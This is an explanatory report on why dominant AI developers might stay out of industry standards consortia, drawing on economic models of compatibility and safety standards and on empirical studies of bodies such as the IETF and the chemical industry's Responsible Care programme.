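# What happens to AI safety standards when the strongest firms stay out of industry consortia

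## Standards consortia and the ways a firm can stay out

A technical standard is a written rule that many organisations apply in the same way, such as the dimensions of a screw thread. Companies often write these rules together in industry groups. Membership is voluntary, so a standard can cover an industry even if its strongest firm did not help write it. In AI security, for example, more than thirty companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Those three firms are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but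 for many AI risks the conduct of those three firms matters more than the number of members.

### Who writes standards

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2004), the two main international standards organisations, publish jointly. As reproduced by HZN, Croatia's national standards body, it defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses a looser definition in the 2016 revision of Circular A-119, its guidance to federal agencies on when to rely on privately written standards. It includes product rules, definitions of terms, test methods and labelling requirements, whoever wrote them, but excludes institutional codes of ethics. An agreed procedure for testing a model for dangerous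 abilities would therefore count as a standard, but a company's published AI principles would not. The looser definition suits the question of absent firms better, because much of what industry groups write never goes before a "recognized body".

Formal standards bodies work through countries. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has one member per country, usually the national standards body. Companies cannot join, so their engineers sit on national committees. Each committee settles a national position, and the national delegations then negotiate. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) calls the result a double consensus, between market players and between countries.

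A standards consortium is a group of firms that writes shared technical rules by its own procedures, outside the formal national and international bodies. According to ISO, consortia emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly in computing and telecommunications. Many of the first were closed groups whose members wanted a specification to beat a rival one in the market. ISO is hardly a neutral source, since consortia compete with it for work, but it also reports that many of them later opened up. It has a procedure for turning consortium texts into international standards, which was used for the OpenDocument file format.

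A de facto standard is a rule that prevails because a strong firm's product uses it, not because a standards body approved it. Adobe's PDF, for example, was a proprietary format long before ISO adopted it. OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998) groups de facto standards with company and industry standards, all of which the private sector develops without the full consensus process.

The 2016 circular lists five features of that process: openness to interested parties, balance (no single interest dominates), due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. These features matter legally. NSS, a company that tests security products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry consortium, under antitrust law. AMTSO relied on a 2004 statute that spares standards organisations "per se" liability,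 under which a court condemns conduct without weighing its effects. The US Justice Department then argued that the court should not dismiss the claim, because whether AMTSO qualified for that protection was an open question of fact (Contreras 2019). A consortium that cannot show balance may therefore run a risk that a formal body does not.

Open membership does not guarantee equal influence. Half of all representatives in the chartered groups of the W3C, the consortium that writes standards for the web, come from 20 organisations, according to *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025).

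### From draft to working practice

Procedures differ between bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* reduces them to six stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and periodic review. At ISO, a proposal needs a simple majority of the countries taking part in the committee, and at least five of them must actively support it and name experts. Both the draft and the final draft then need two-thirds of those countries in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Consortia set their own rules and can move faster. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists the group's proposal for confidential sharing of AI incidents as a request for comments, so it is still a draft.

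Many things can keep firms from adopting a standard after it is published. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the development of a standard for AI "bills of materials", which are inventories of the models and datasets inside a product. Early drafts tried to capture every detail of an AI system, and practitioners pushed back each time. The paper recommends that others put adoption ahead of completeness.

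The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, uses the distinction to rank its specifications. Under the rules in Housley (2011), *Standards Track Maturity Levels*, a published specification becomes an "Internet Standard" only after at least two independent implementations work together and are widely deployed. Very few specifications had been promoted in the preceding decade, according to IETF's *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*. That is weaker evidence of disuse than it looks, because someone has to request the promotion, and a protocol can carry heavy traffic without it.

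Practice can also diverge from the written standard. *It Takes a Village* (2025) points out that engineers update reference implementations (working code that shows how to apply a protocol) more often than they update the specification, so the code often becomes the de facto standard. Whoever maintains the dominant implementation then has considerable influence over the standard, even without belonging to the consortium.

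*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says that concrete standards help with the dangers of frontier AI "only insofar as they are complied with", and that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough.

### Compatibility standards and safety standards

A compatibility standard is a rule that lets products work together, such as the thread size of nuts and bolts (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011, *Four Paths to Compatibility*). A safety standard is a rule that reduces harm, much of which would fall on people other than the firm that pays to comply. For example, a drug company pays for the child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle, but the cap protects toddlers, who don't buy the medicine. Security standards are similar, because a breach at one company often hurts its customers and strangers. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010), a report for the British government, lists eight purposes of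 standards and separates compatibility from health and safety.

The difference determines how much a firm loses by staying out. Farrell and Simcoe describe a game between two firms that must each pick a design. Both earn more if their designs match, and the firm whose preferred design is chosen earns extra. So the firms may fight hard over which design to share, but neither wants to end up alone. A small bolt maker with its own thread size soon has no customers. The incentive to match comes from the network effect, the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it or products compatible with it. This incentive is weaker for a firm so large that the others must match its design, which is one reason a dominant firm can gain by staying out.

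A firm may have no such reason to adopt a safety standard. A drug company that kept the old cap would save money, and its bottles would still fit on every shelf. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) found from case studies that internet protocols succeed most easily when those who must do the work also gain the most from it. Safety standards often don't meet that condition. A holdout then needs another reason to join, such as pressure from a large customer, a court or a regulator, or fear of a scandal.

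A standard can be of both kinds. A scheme for sharing incident reports exists to prevent harm, but each participant also learns more as others contribute, and reports in a common format are easier to compare. A firm that stays out may lose some of these benefits, and how much it loses depends on whether it already sees most of the incidents itself.

### Joining and complying

A holdout is a firm that does not join a standards body, even though the body wants its standard to govern the firm's conduct. Whether a firm joins is separate from whether it follows the standard, so there are four possible combinations.

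| | Follows the standard in practice | Does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Joins the body** | Joins and complies: helps to write the rule and works by it | Joins without complying: has a voice in the text, but its own practice does not change |
| **Stays out** | Complies without joining: applies a text that others wrote | Does neither: keeps its own practice |

Some firms join a consortium to monitor its work or steer it away from their own business, so members that don't comply with its standards aren't necessarily hypocrites. Farrell and Simcoe mention Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several standards bodies to stop new standards from encroaching on its core technology. A long membership list is therefore poor evidence that any member has changed its behaviour.

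A firm can comply with a consortium's standard without joining only if it can obtain the text, which early consortia did not always release. If the text is public, an outsider can comply fully, but its competitors may have written the rules to suit themselves.

A firm can also be only partly involved in developing a standard. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that began in a consortium open to any technical person and then moved to Ecma, a standards association that admits only member organisations. Researchers from Microsoft and Qualcomm worked on it in the consortium. The paper does not name either company as a member of the Ecma committee, and researchers from outside that committee served only as technical advisers.

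A firm that stays out can go further and found a rival body. It can then write a standard around what it already does, and point to that standard when critics ask why it ignores the first one. But joining another body does not prove rivalry. OpenAI and Anthropic were founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, a security consortium, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported. Both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Both bodies are older than the Open Secure AI Alliance, so nobody founded them to oppose it, and two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, are also on NVIDIA's list of alliance partners in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety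 and Security*. "Holdout" describes a firm's relation to one particular body, not its attitude to safety.

### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

Adoption means that holdouts come to follow the standard in practice, whether or not they join. The test is whether a holdout now meets a requirement that it did not meet when the standard came out. If the firm already met the requirement, its compliance is no evidence that the standard had any effect. The strength of the evidence also depends on how compliance is demonstrated. OMB uses the term "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that a product or process fulfils specified requirements, from a supplier's own declaration to outside inspection and certification. For a safety rule that customers cannot check for themselves, the supplier's word is weak evidence.

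A fork occurs when two or more rival standards govern the same matter, firms of some weight follow each, and a product or procedure that satisfies one standard does not automatically satisfy another. The many formats for digital images are not a fork because they serve different purposes, with some suited to small files and others to high quality. The CDMA and TDMA systems for mobile phones competed for the same job, and according to Farrell and Simcoe the contest ended in stalemate, with a significant share of the world market for each.

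Irrelevance is harder to establish. A standard is irrelevant if the strongest firms' products and procedures would be the same had nobody published it, even if every small firm in the industry follows it. No one can observe that counterfactual directly, so the practical test is to look for traces of the standard in what the strongest firms do, such as a redesigned product, a new contract term or a changed internal procedure. Thaler and Aboba list three signs of a failed protocol (no mainstream implementations, no deployment and no use), but warn that every protocol shows all three on the day it appears. They would wait five to ten years before judging an average one.

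On that timetable, nobody could call a consortium founded in July 2026 a failure until the 2030s. But a rule for testing AI agents could go out of date before then. Standards bodies generally review their texts at least every five years, and the AI Standards Hub expects AI to need more frequent revisions. A standard that arrives too late is almost no use to the people it might have protected. After a few months, it is fair to report "no effect yet" and give the date of the assessment.

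One case can pass through several outcomes. The makers of 56K modems, which carried internet traffic over telephone lines, first split between two incompatible technologies and then settled on a protocol with elements of both. The case was therefore a fork at first and adoption later.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show when a dominant firm gains by staying out, given stated assumptions about costs and customers, but not how often those assumptions hold. Statistical studies can compare how members of a scheme and non-members behave across many firms. However, firms choose whether to join, and the ones that do may have been more careful to begin with. Case histories give the order of events and often the motives, but they are a skewed sample because people write books about spectacular format wars and seldom about standards that failed with little notice.

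The record of AI standards bodies up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period. Cases in which a firm joined a consortium after years outside come closest to an experiment, because the same firm can be compared before and after joining. However, a new law or public scandal often came at the same time and could also explain any change. Legal texts show what a government or large buyer could compel a firm to do, but not whether anyone will enforce it.

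None of this is settled. Even for compatibility standards, Farrell and Simcoe found little systematic evidence in 2011 comparing the different routes to a common standard.

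## Economic models of a dominant firm outside the group

A leading firm's reasons for staying out of a standards group can depend on the type of standard. Joining a group that writes a compatibility standard may help the firm's rivals more than the firm itself, while complying with a safety standard may cost more than it brings in. Economists have modelled the compatibility problem in detail since the 1980s. For safety standards, the most useful models come from work on pollution treaties and voluntary environmental programmes.

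### Why a leader may refuse compatibility

In the model that Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built, consumers will pay more for a product if they expect its network to be large. They guess the size of each network, the firms decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the guesses turn out to be right. The price that firm *i* can charge is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *A* + *v*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) − *z*

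Here *A* is the most any consumer would pay for the product without a network, *v*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) is the extra value of a network with *y<sub>i</sub>* users, and *z* is the total sales of all firms. If the products are incompatible, a firm with more users has a larger *y* and can charge more. Compatibility gives every firm the same *y*, so the leader's premium disappears. Katz and Shapiro conclude that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it.

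For example, suppose a leader has 60% of users and its rivals have 40%, and each user values a product at 10 times the share of all users it can reach. If the rivals' products work with one another but not with the leader's, the leader's product is worth 6 and theirs are worth 4 each. The products are otherwise identical and the rivals sell at cost, so the leader can charge up to 2 above cost without losing users. If all the firms join one standard, every product is worth 10 and the leader's margin falls to 0.

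With 100 users, the leader loses 120 in profit. Each user's benefit after paying the margin rises from 4 to 10, a total gain of 600. Society is therefore 480 better off, but the leader would still refuse.

In principle, someone could pay the leader to join. Katz and Shapiro show that such payments, for example licence fees, make a common standard more likely. In this example, the rivals can't afford to pay because they sell at cost both before and after the leader joins. All the gains go to users, who take no part in the negotiation. The original model leaves firms some profit after they join, so a fee can sometimes work. But Katz and Shapiro find that even when firms can pay one another freely, they may reject a standard that would benefit society, because consumers receive part of the gain.

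The leader also has a stake in whether its rivals cooperate without it. Suppose that the 40% consists of two firms with 20% each.

| Arrangement | Value of leader's product | Value of a rival's product | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms incompatible | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The two rivals link up without the leader | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All three firms compatible | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The leader prefers staying out to joining, but would most prefer that there be no consortium. Katz and Shapiro prove a similar result in their model. If total sales are low enough to begin with, firms outside the group sell less when some firms make their products compatible. Without that condition, the opposite can happen. Consumers may come to expect an outsider to take the whole market, and the firms with compatible products can then be among those that shut down.

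The leader's margin falls to zero in the example only because the products are otherwise identical. If the leader's product were also better by 3, joining would cut the margin from 5 to 3, and the leader would break even if its sales grew from 60 users to 100. A leader with some other advantage can therefore gain from joining a standard that greatly expands the market. The reduction in margin from joining also depends on the leader's share, and would be 8 at a 90% share and zero at 50%. If the leader had 40% against a united 60%, its product would be inferior, and it would want to join.

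Firms seem to change their stance on compatibility as their market position changes. WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar when WordStar dominated word processing, then resisted compatibility with challengers after it took the lead.

Whether the leader can block compatibility depends on the technology and the law. A joint standard needs the leader's consent, but a rival can build an adapter without it. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM machines. Katz and Shapiro point out that patents and copyright largely determine whether a small firm can do this alone, and that a large firm may go to court to stop it. Safety standards have no close equivalent to the adapter, since a rival can't run safety tests on the leader's behalf.

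Some economists think this literature exaggerates the problem. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that firms can resolve many network effects through ownership and contracts. Vanberg (2005), in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives*, concludes that government compatibility requirements would not outperform a competitive market. Neither argument applies well to harm suffered by people who have no contract with the firm.

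The arithmetic also applies to incident sharing. A leading AI developer that sees 60% of all incidents should pool its reports with its rivals if its main aim is to prevent accidents, but stay out if it wants to know more than they do.

### Leaders, followers and rival standards

In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) observe that firms choose between fighting over which standard will prevail and competing within a shared one. With two firms, this gives three games. In the first, both firms prefer to fight, each hoping to own the standard. In the second, both want a common standard but disagree about which. In the third, known as "pesky little brother", a leader wants to remain incompatible while a follower wants to be compatible with it.

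Simcoe and Watson (2019) assign payoffs to these choices in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*. Each firm gets a private benefit *b* from using its own preferred technology, perhaps because it holds the patents or already sells products based on it. It also gets *c* if both firms use the same technology, and *c* can be negative for a firm that wants to be different.

If *b* = 2 for both firms and *c* is 4 for the follower and −4 for the leader, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When each firm uses its own technology, the follower can do better by copying the leader. The leader then does better by switching to the follower's technology, and the follower does better by switching back. In the only equilibrium, both firms choose at random, each using the leader's technology three-quarters of the time, and their products match 62.5% of the time. Simcoe and Watson compare this to a game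 of cat and mouse, which ends only when something changes the payoffs, such as a court or a major customer that insists on compatibility. If *b* were 5, each firm would keep its own technology, and the fork would be stable.

When both firms want a common standard, a fork is a mistake. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 4 for both, each firm could hold out for its own design three-quarters of the time, hoping that the other will give in. They would then choose the same design only 37.5% of the time and earn 3 each on average. A firm that agreed to use its rival's design would earn 4, which is also more than it would earn in a fork, so both firms have reason to make a deal. Simcoe and Watson warn that a deal is harder to reach when *b* is large and comes from money already spent.

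Outsiders can't easily tell which game the firms are playing. A leader that rejects a consortium's draft may object to that particular draft or to any common standard. Simcoe and Watson suggest watching how the leader behaves over time. If it abandons its own earlier choice whenever a rival matches that choice, it wants to be incompatible, and redrafting the standard won't bring it in.

### Users who wait for one another

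A new standard can also fail because users stay with the old one, a problem Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled in 1985. If users choose one after another and all know that the others prefer the new standard, the first can switch, confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, they may all wait.

Suppose a user gets 7 from the old standard, 10 from the new one if others also switch, and 3 from switching alone. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance that others will follow is above 4 in 7, or about 57%. Everyone may prefer the new standard and still keep the old one because each thinks the chance is only 50%. Talking beforehand doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since users may have reasons to misstate what they want.

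A large firm can break the deadlock more easily than a small one because a large part of the network switches with it, and smaller firms may then want to follow. A consortium without the leader therefore lacks the firm best placed to get the others to switch.

### Safety standards lack the pull of a network

None of this gives a firm much reason to adopt a pure safety standard. Suppose that complying costs a firm 5 and saves it 2, for instance through fewer breaches of its own systems. The firm loses 3 by complying, so it needs a reward or penalty worth at least 3, however many other firms comply. Compliance could still benefit society overall. If it also spares other people harm worth 20, the total benefit is 22 for a cost of 5.

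The fine multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least 3. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must be at least 30.

The number of firms that comply can matter when firms compete. Suppose 2 of the 5 in compliance costs is business lost to rivals that release products earlier by skipping the safety work. If every rival complied, that loss would disappear and the gap would shrink from 3 to 1. A dominant holdout makes compliance more expensive for everyone else because it is the rival most able to take their customers. But even universal compliance leaves a gap of 1, so the standard would still need some reward or penalty to sustain it.

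A costly rule can occasionally benefit the whole industry. Katz and Shapiro note that firms in a concentrated market may all profit when their costs per unit rise together, because they then produce less and prices go up. A leader might therefore welcome a safety standard if it bound every competitor. Customers would pay higher prices, and antitrust authorities might reasonably ask whether safety was the real purpose.

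### How much harm the members cover

A standard can change the behaviour of every member and still do little about the total harm. The relation is

fall in total harm = effectiveness × share of harm covered

where effectiveness is the proportion by which the standard cuts harm at firms that follow it. If a standard halves harm but holdouts cause 70% of it, the total falls by 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Even a perfect standard could not cut the total by more than 30%.

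The formula can help decide where to put effort. If a holdout that causes 40% of all harm adopted the standard, the reduction would rise from 15% to 35%. Improving the standard so that it prevented 90% of harm from existing members, a much harder technical task, would raise the reduction only to 27%. Recruiting a hundred small firms that together cause 1% of harm would add half a percentage point.

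The formula assumes that harm does not move between companies. If a tenth of the members' business moved to the holdouts because compliance made members slower or more expensive, the reduction would fall from 15% to 13.5%. Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can look for the least protected model, so stricter rules at other companies may only redirect that person. But a holdout may also copy a good published method without joining, so the share of harm covered can exceed the members' share.

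For frontier AI, each firm's share of the harm is uncertain. Past incidents give some idea of which firms cause ordinary harm, but much less of which would cause a rare disaster. The firms with the most capable models probably account for more of the disaster risk than their share of customers suggests.

### Coalitions that nobody can enforce

A group of firms might cooperate without outside enforcement if each suffers some of the harm that the others cause. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies this problem for countries that share a resource such as clean air. No world government can make them keep a treaty, so the treaty must be one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

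The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through a version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each country benefits from everyone's pollution cuts but pays only for its own, and the cost rises with the square of the amount it cuts. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
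|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The coalition stops at three countries because a fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. All ten would be far better off if they all joined, but the stable treaty achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

The coalition holds together because members respond to departures. If a country leaves, the others cut pollution less, which hurts that country too. In a large group, one departure changes the others' efforts so little that this threat is weak. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, coalitions can include anywhere from no countries to all of them, but according to FAO, large coalitions form only when cooperation would gain little.

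Frontier AI has few leading developers, and under the same formulas a coalition of all the players is stable if there are only three. It is barely stable, because a firm that left would do exactly as well as one that stayed. The model also assumes that the players bear all the harm, whereas AI developers would bear only part of it. If they bore a tenth, even a coalition of every developer would make only a tenth of the effort that was best for society.

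Unlike countries, firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce. FAO shows that if the agreed penalty is large enough, cooperation is the best choice for each side, whatever the other does. Competition law limits this solution, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

### Badges and lenient standards bodies

A group can also reward its members directly. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members pay the cost of meeting the programme's rules and in return share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. The club has to attract members and stop them from enjoying the reputation without following the rules. Strict rules make membership more credible but deter some firms from joining.

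In the earlier example, a badge would have to be worth at least 3 to make a firm both join and comply. The badge would also have to depend on compliance, because a firm that could join and keep it without meeting the rules would get the 3 and save the 5. The club therefore needs audits and a willingness to expel members.

The club model suggests why the best-known firms may be hard to recruit. An unknown start-up might get a benefit of 4 from the badge, while a famous developer gets only 1 because customers already have a view of it. The leader's membership would also make the badge more valuable to its competitors. A dominant firm faces much the same problem in the compatibility models, where joining would mean sharing its network rather than its reputation.

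A leader that wants approval can choose who gives it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study firms that need an outside certifier's approval to persuade users that a technology is good. A strict certifier's approval is more convincing but harder to get. In their working paper, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

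As an invented example, suppose users adopt a technology once its appeal reaches 10. A strong firm's technology starts at 8, so a mild endorsement worth 2 is enough. A weaker firm's technology starts at 4 and needs a strict endorsement, or a concession such as free licensing, to make up the other 6.

The evidence fits the model fairly well. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, examines real standards bodies and finds that those oriented towards technology sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and that better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. A lenient body is therefore not proof of a poor standard, at least when users can judge the technology for themselves. This inference is weaker for safety, because the people at risk may not be users, and a firm can satisfy its customers with an endorsement that would not satisfy the people at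 risk.

A sponsor with few certifiers to choose from must make more concessions than it would like. Each new AI standards body gives a frontier developer another option if it finds the existing ones too strict.

### Predicting who joins which alliance

In 1995, Robert Axelrod and colleagues tested a model of this kind on the computer companies that split into two alliances over the UNIX operating system in 1988. They assumed that a company prefers a larger alliance but dislikes sharing one with rivals, especially close rivals. They looked for arrangements in which no single company would do better by switching sides.

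For example, say two close rivals each have a size of 5, and a third company has a size of 2. Each company values an alliance at the combined size of its partners, minus 1.5 times the size of any close rival in it. If all three join, each large company gets 5 + 2 − 7.5 = −0.5, so either would rather leave. The large companies end up in separate alliances, and the small one can join either.

The model's predicted split of nine companies into two alliances came close to the real one. That is fairly impressive, since there are 256 possible splits, counting the one in which all nine stay together. But this is only one episode, and the researchers already knew the outcome. The companies were also choosing between two alliances, so the test gives little evidence about when a firm stays out of every group.

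If the result holds more widely, a leader is least likely to join a consortium founded by its closest competitors, and a warmer invitation would not change that. A body run by customers, insurers or a government might have a better chance of recruiting it.

### What the models imply for adoption, forks and irrelevance

A holdout is most likely to adopt a compatibility standard when the rest of the industry together has a larger network, or when the holdout has some other advantage that survives joining. A fork is likely when close rivals have each invested heavily in their own designs. van Wegberg (2003) argues that such competition between standards groups can harm compatibility but also helps to counter delaying tactics inside a group. The group's standard is likely to become irrelevant when the leader has most of the users and can block adapters.

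Without a reward or penalty large enough to make compliance worthwhile, a pure safety standard doesn't change what the strongest firms do, however many others adopt it. A small reward for appearing safe may lead a dominant firm to write its own, weaker standard, because it can earn the reward more easily that way. The firm will adopt the shared standard only if the reward or penalty depends on actual compliance and is large enough to change its decision, which may mean larger than any other firm would need.

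These predictions leave out forces that could reverse them, probably the most important being shared blame after an accident. Suppose a serious accident at any AI company would cost the industry 100 in lost sales, divided by market share. A leader with 60% of the market would lose 60. If its compliance cut the chance of an accident by five percentage points, that would be worth 3, exactly enough to close the gap. For a firm with 10% of the market, the same reduction would be worth only 0.5. The leader would then have more reason to comply than its smaller rivals, and would also want them to comply.

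Fear of regulation can similarly give a firm a reason to comply. If a new law would cost the firm 30, and voluntary compliance made that law ten percentage points less likely, compliance would again be worth 3. But legislators can check whether a firm is a member much more easily than whether it runs its safety tests properly. If membership alone reassures them, a firm may join without changing its practices.

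A firm's reputation also depends on more than whether it belongs to the group. Employees may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless, and a company may find it embarrassing to abandon a rule it has publicly promised to follow. The simple models here mostly assume that firms make each decision only once. In practice, firms meet again in other standards groups, where one that refused to cooperate last year may need its rivals' votes.

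## Statistical studies of consortia, voluntary programmes and AI companies' promises

The 1988 split over UNIX suggested that close rivals avoid each other's alliances, but it involved only nine companies. Researchers have since built much larger samples, because many standards bodies publish their drafts and ask companies to declare relevant patents. These records show who helped write a standard more clearly than what the standard changed. The best evidence on companies' conduct comes from the chemical industry, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Researchers studying AI companies have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish about themselves.

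### Who joins a consortium

Many consortia work alongside a formal standards body. Baron and Pohlmann (2013), in *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia*, asked whether such groups bring together rivals or companies whose inventions complement one another. They examined 121 computing and telecommunications standards that formal bodies issued between 1992 and 2009, each covered by patents from at least four companies. For each standard, they counted the patents each participating company held in the relevant technical fields, then calculated how closely each pair of companies' counts correlated across those fields. A correlation near 1 means that both companies concentrate on the same fields, and a negative one means that they specialise in different fields. They counted only patents filed one to six years before the standard's first release, so that cooperation inside the consortium could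 not affect the measure.

Pairs of companies in the same consortium had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for other pairs working on the same standard. Companies with an unusual specialism were less likely to join, while those with more employees than the average contributor were more likely to. Baron and Pohlmann suggest that rivals use consortia to settle disputes early because they could drag on in a formal committee.

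The patent result seems to contradict the UNIX result, but the companies faced different choices. In 1988 the UNIX companies had to choose between two alliances that backed competing systems. The companies in the patent sample were all contributing to one standard already, and were bargaining over whose technology would go into it. Rivals may therefore join separate alliances when they are choosing between standards, and the same consortium once they want a common one. If so, a leader that stays out of a consortium full of its competitors may be objecting to the common standard rather than to their presence.

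This sample includes only companies that declared patents on a standard, so it omits true holdouts, meaning firms that ignored the standard altogether. It also omits standards that a consortium wrote alone, such as Blu-ray. Baron and Pohlmann did not test whether membership changed what any company did.

### Influence for members, delay for committees

In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) looked at whether membership in outside consortia affected companies' work in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes standards for mobile phone networks. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because companies that are active in one group tend to be active in others. Leiponen therefore used two events that changed the connections between companies, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. Taking part in consortia led companies to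 contribute more to new 3GPP specifications. The contacts they made there also helped them get changes into specifications already under way.

Members also seem to build on one another's inventions. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, studied 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005. Companies that met in a technical consortium became more likely to cite each other's patents when they later patented technology essential to UMTS, a third-generation mobile standard.

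A firm that stays out therefore gives up some influence over the standard's text. That could hurt a small equipment maker but may matter less to a dominant firm. Both studies measure influence on the standard and on later inventions, so neither shows whether joining a consortium made firms more likely to follow the finished standard.

When commercial firms do join, standard setting slows down. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of a paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, measured the delay at the IETF, which develops many internet protocols. The sample contains 2,601 drafts that were revised at least once, all submitted between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was rapidly commercialising. Simcoe measured commercial interest by each committee's "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to dot-com or dot-net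 organisations.

Commercial committees might be slow because they handle harder technology. Simcoe tested this using a second kind of IETF document, which gives information or describes an experiment but is not an IETF-endorsed standard. These documents go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder technology were the only cause, the delay in commercial committees would be the same for both kinds of document.

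Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation delayed a standard by 7.8 days. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which works out at a delay of 234 days, or about eight months, for a typical standard. The average standard in the sample took 774 days. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took another three to six months, perhaps because such authors have little to offer a large company in exchange for its support.

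The comparison is weakened because people drafting a contentious standard could avoid the argument by publishing it as an unendorsed document, and the records don't show a draft's category until late in the process. Simcoe tried to correct for this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version, which indicate whether the drafters intended to write a standard.

Eight months is a long time in AI, where a test can go out of date within a year. A consortium may publish sooner because the strongest developers are absent, but this is an advantage only if those firms then use what it publishes.

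### Which internet standards came into use

In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) assembled 8,711 RFCs (the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its work), 2.4 million emails and records of 4,512 authors. They found that protocols had become more complex and slower to produce, and they built statistical models of which ones came into use.

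A smaller study, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), gives a clearer idea of which features predict a protocol's success. Compatibility with what people had already installed was crucial for extensions and new versions, but mattered much less for entirely new protocols. The ability to improve performance was also important. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* reports that many protocols with a sound design and a clear purpose have still failed.

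By analogy, a safety rule that extends tests a developer already runs should spread more easily than one that requires a new process. But few safety rules have the other advantage of making a product perform better.

These studies also leave out many failures. About 40% of the drafts in Simcoe's sample had not become RFCs, so a study of RFCs would miss them. Deployment is hard to observe too. For a study published on the IETF's website, the engineer Christian Huitema randomly sampled 20 RFCs from each of 1998, 2008 and 2018 and asked their authors whether anyone had implemented them. Authors know their own protocols well, but they are less neutral than outsiders.

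### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

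The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a firm could begin by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In its first decade, the association expelled no members for failing to meet the requirements.

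King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry. They used government emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the data cover chemicals as different as war gases and food colouring, and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

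The firms that joined were larger, concentrated more on chemicals, and had names that more business students recognised. This fits the idea that prominent firms have the most to lose when the public blames a whole industry. But members also polluted more than other firms in the same business. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, since a company in trouble could say it had followed the industry's accepted practices.

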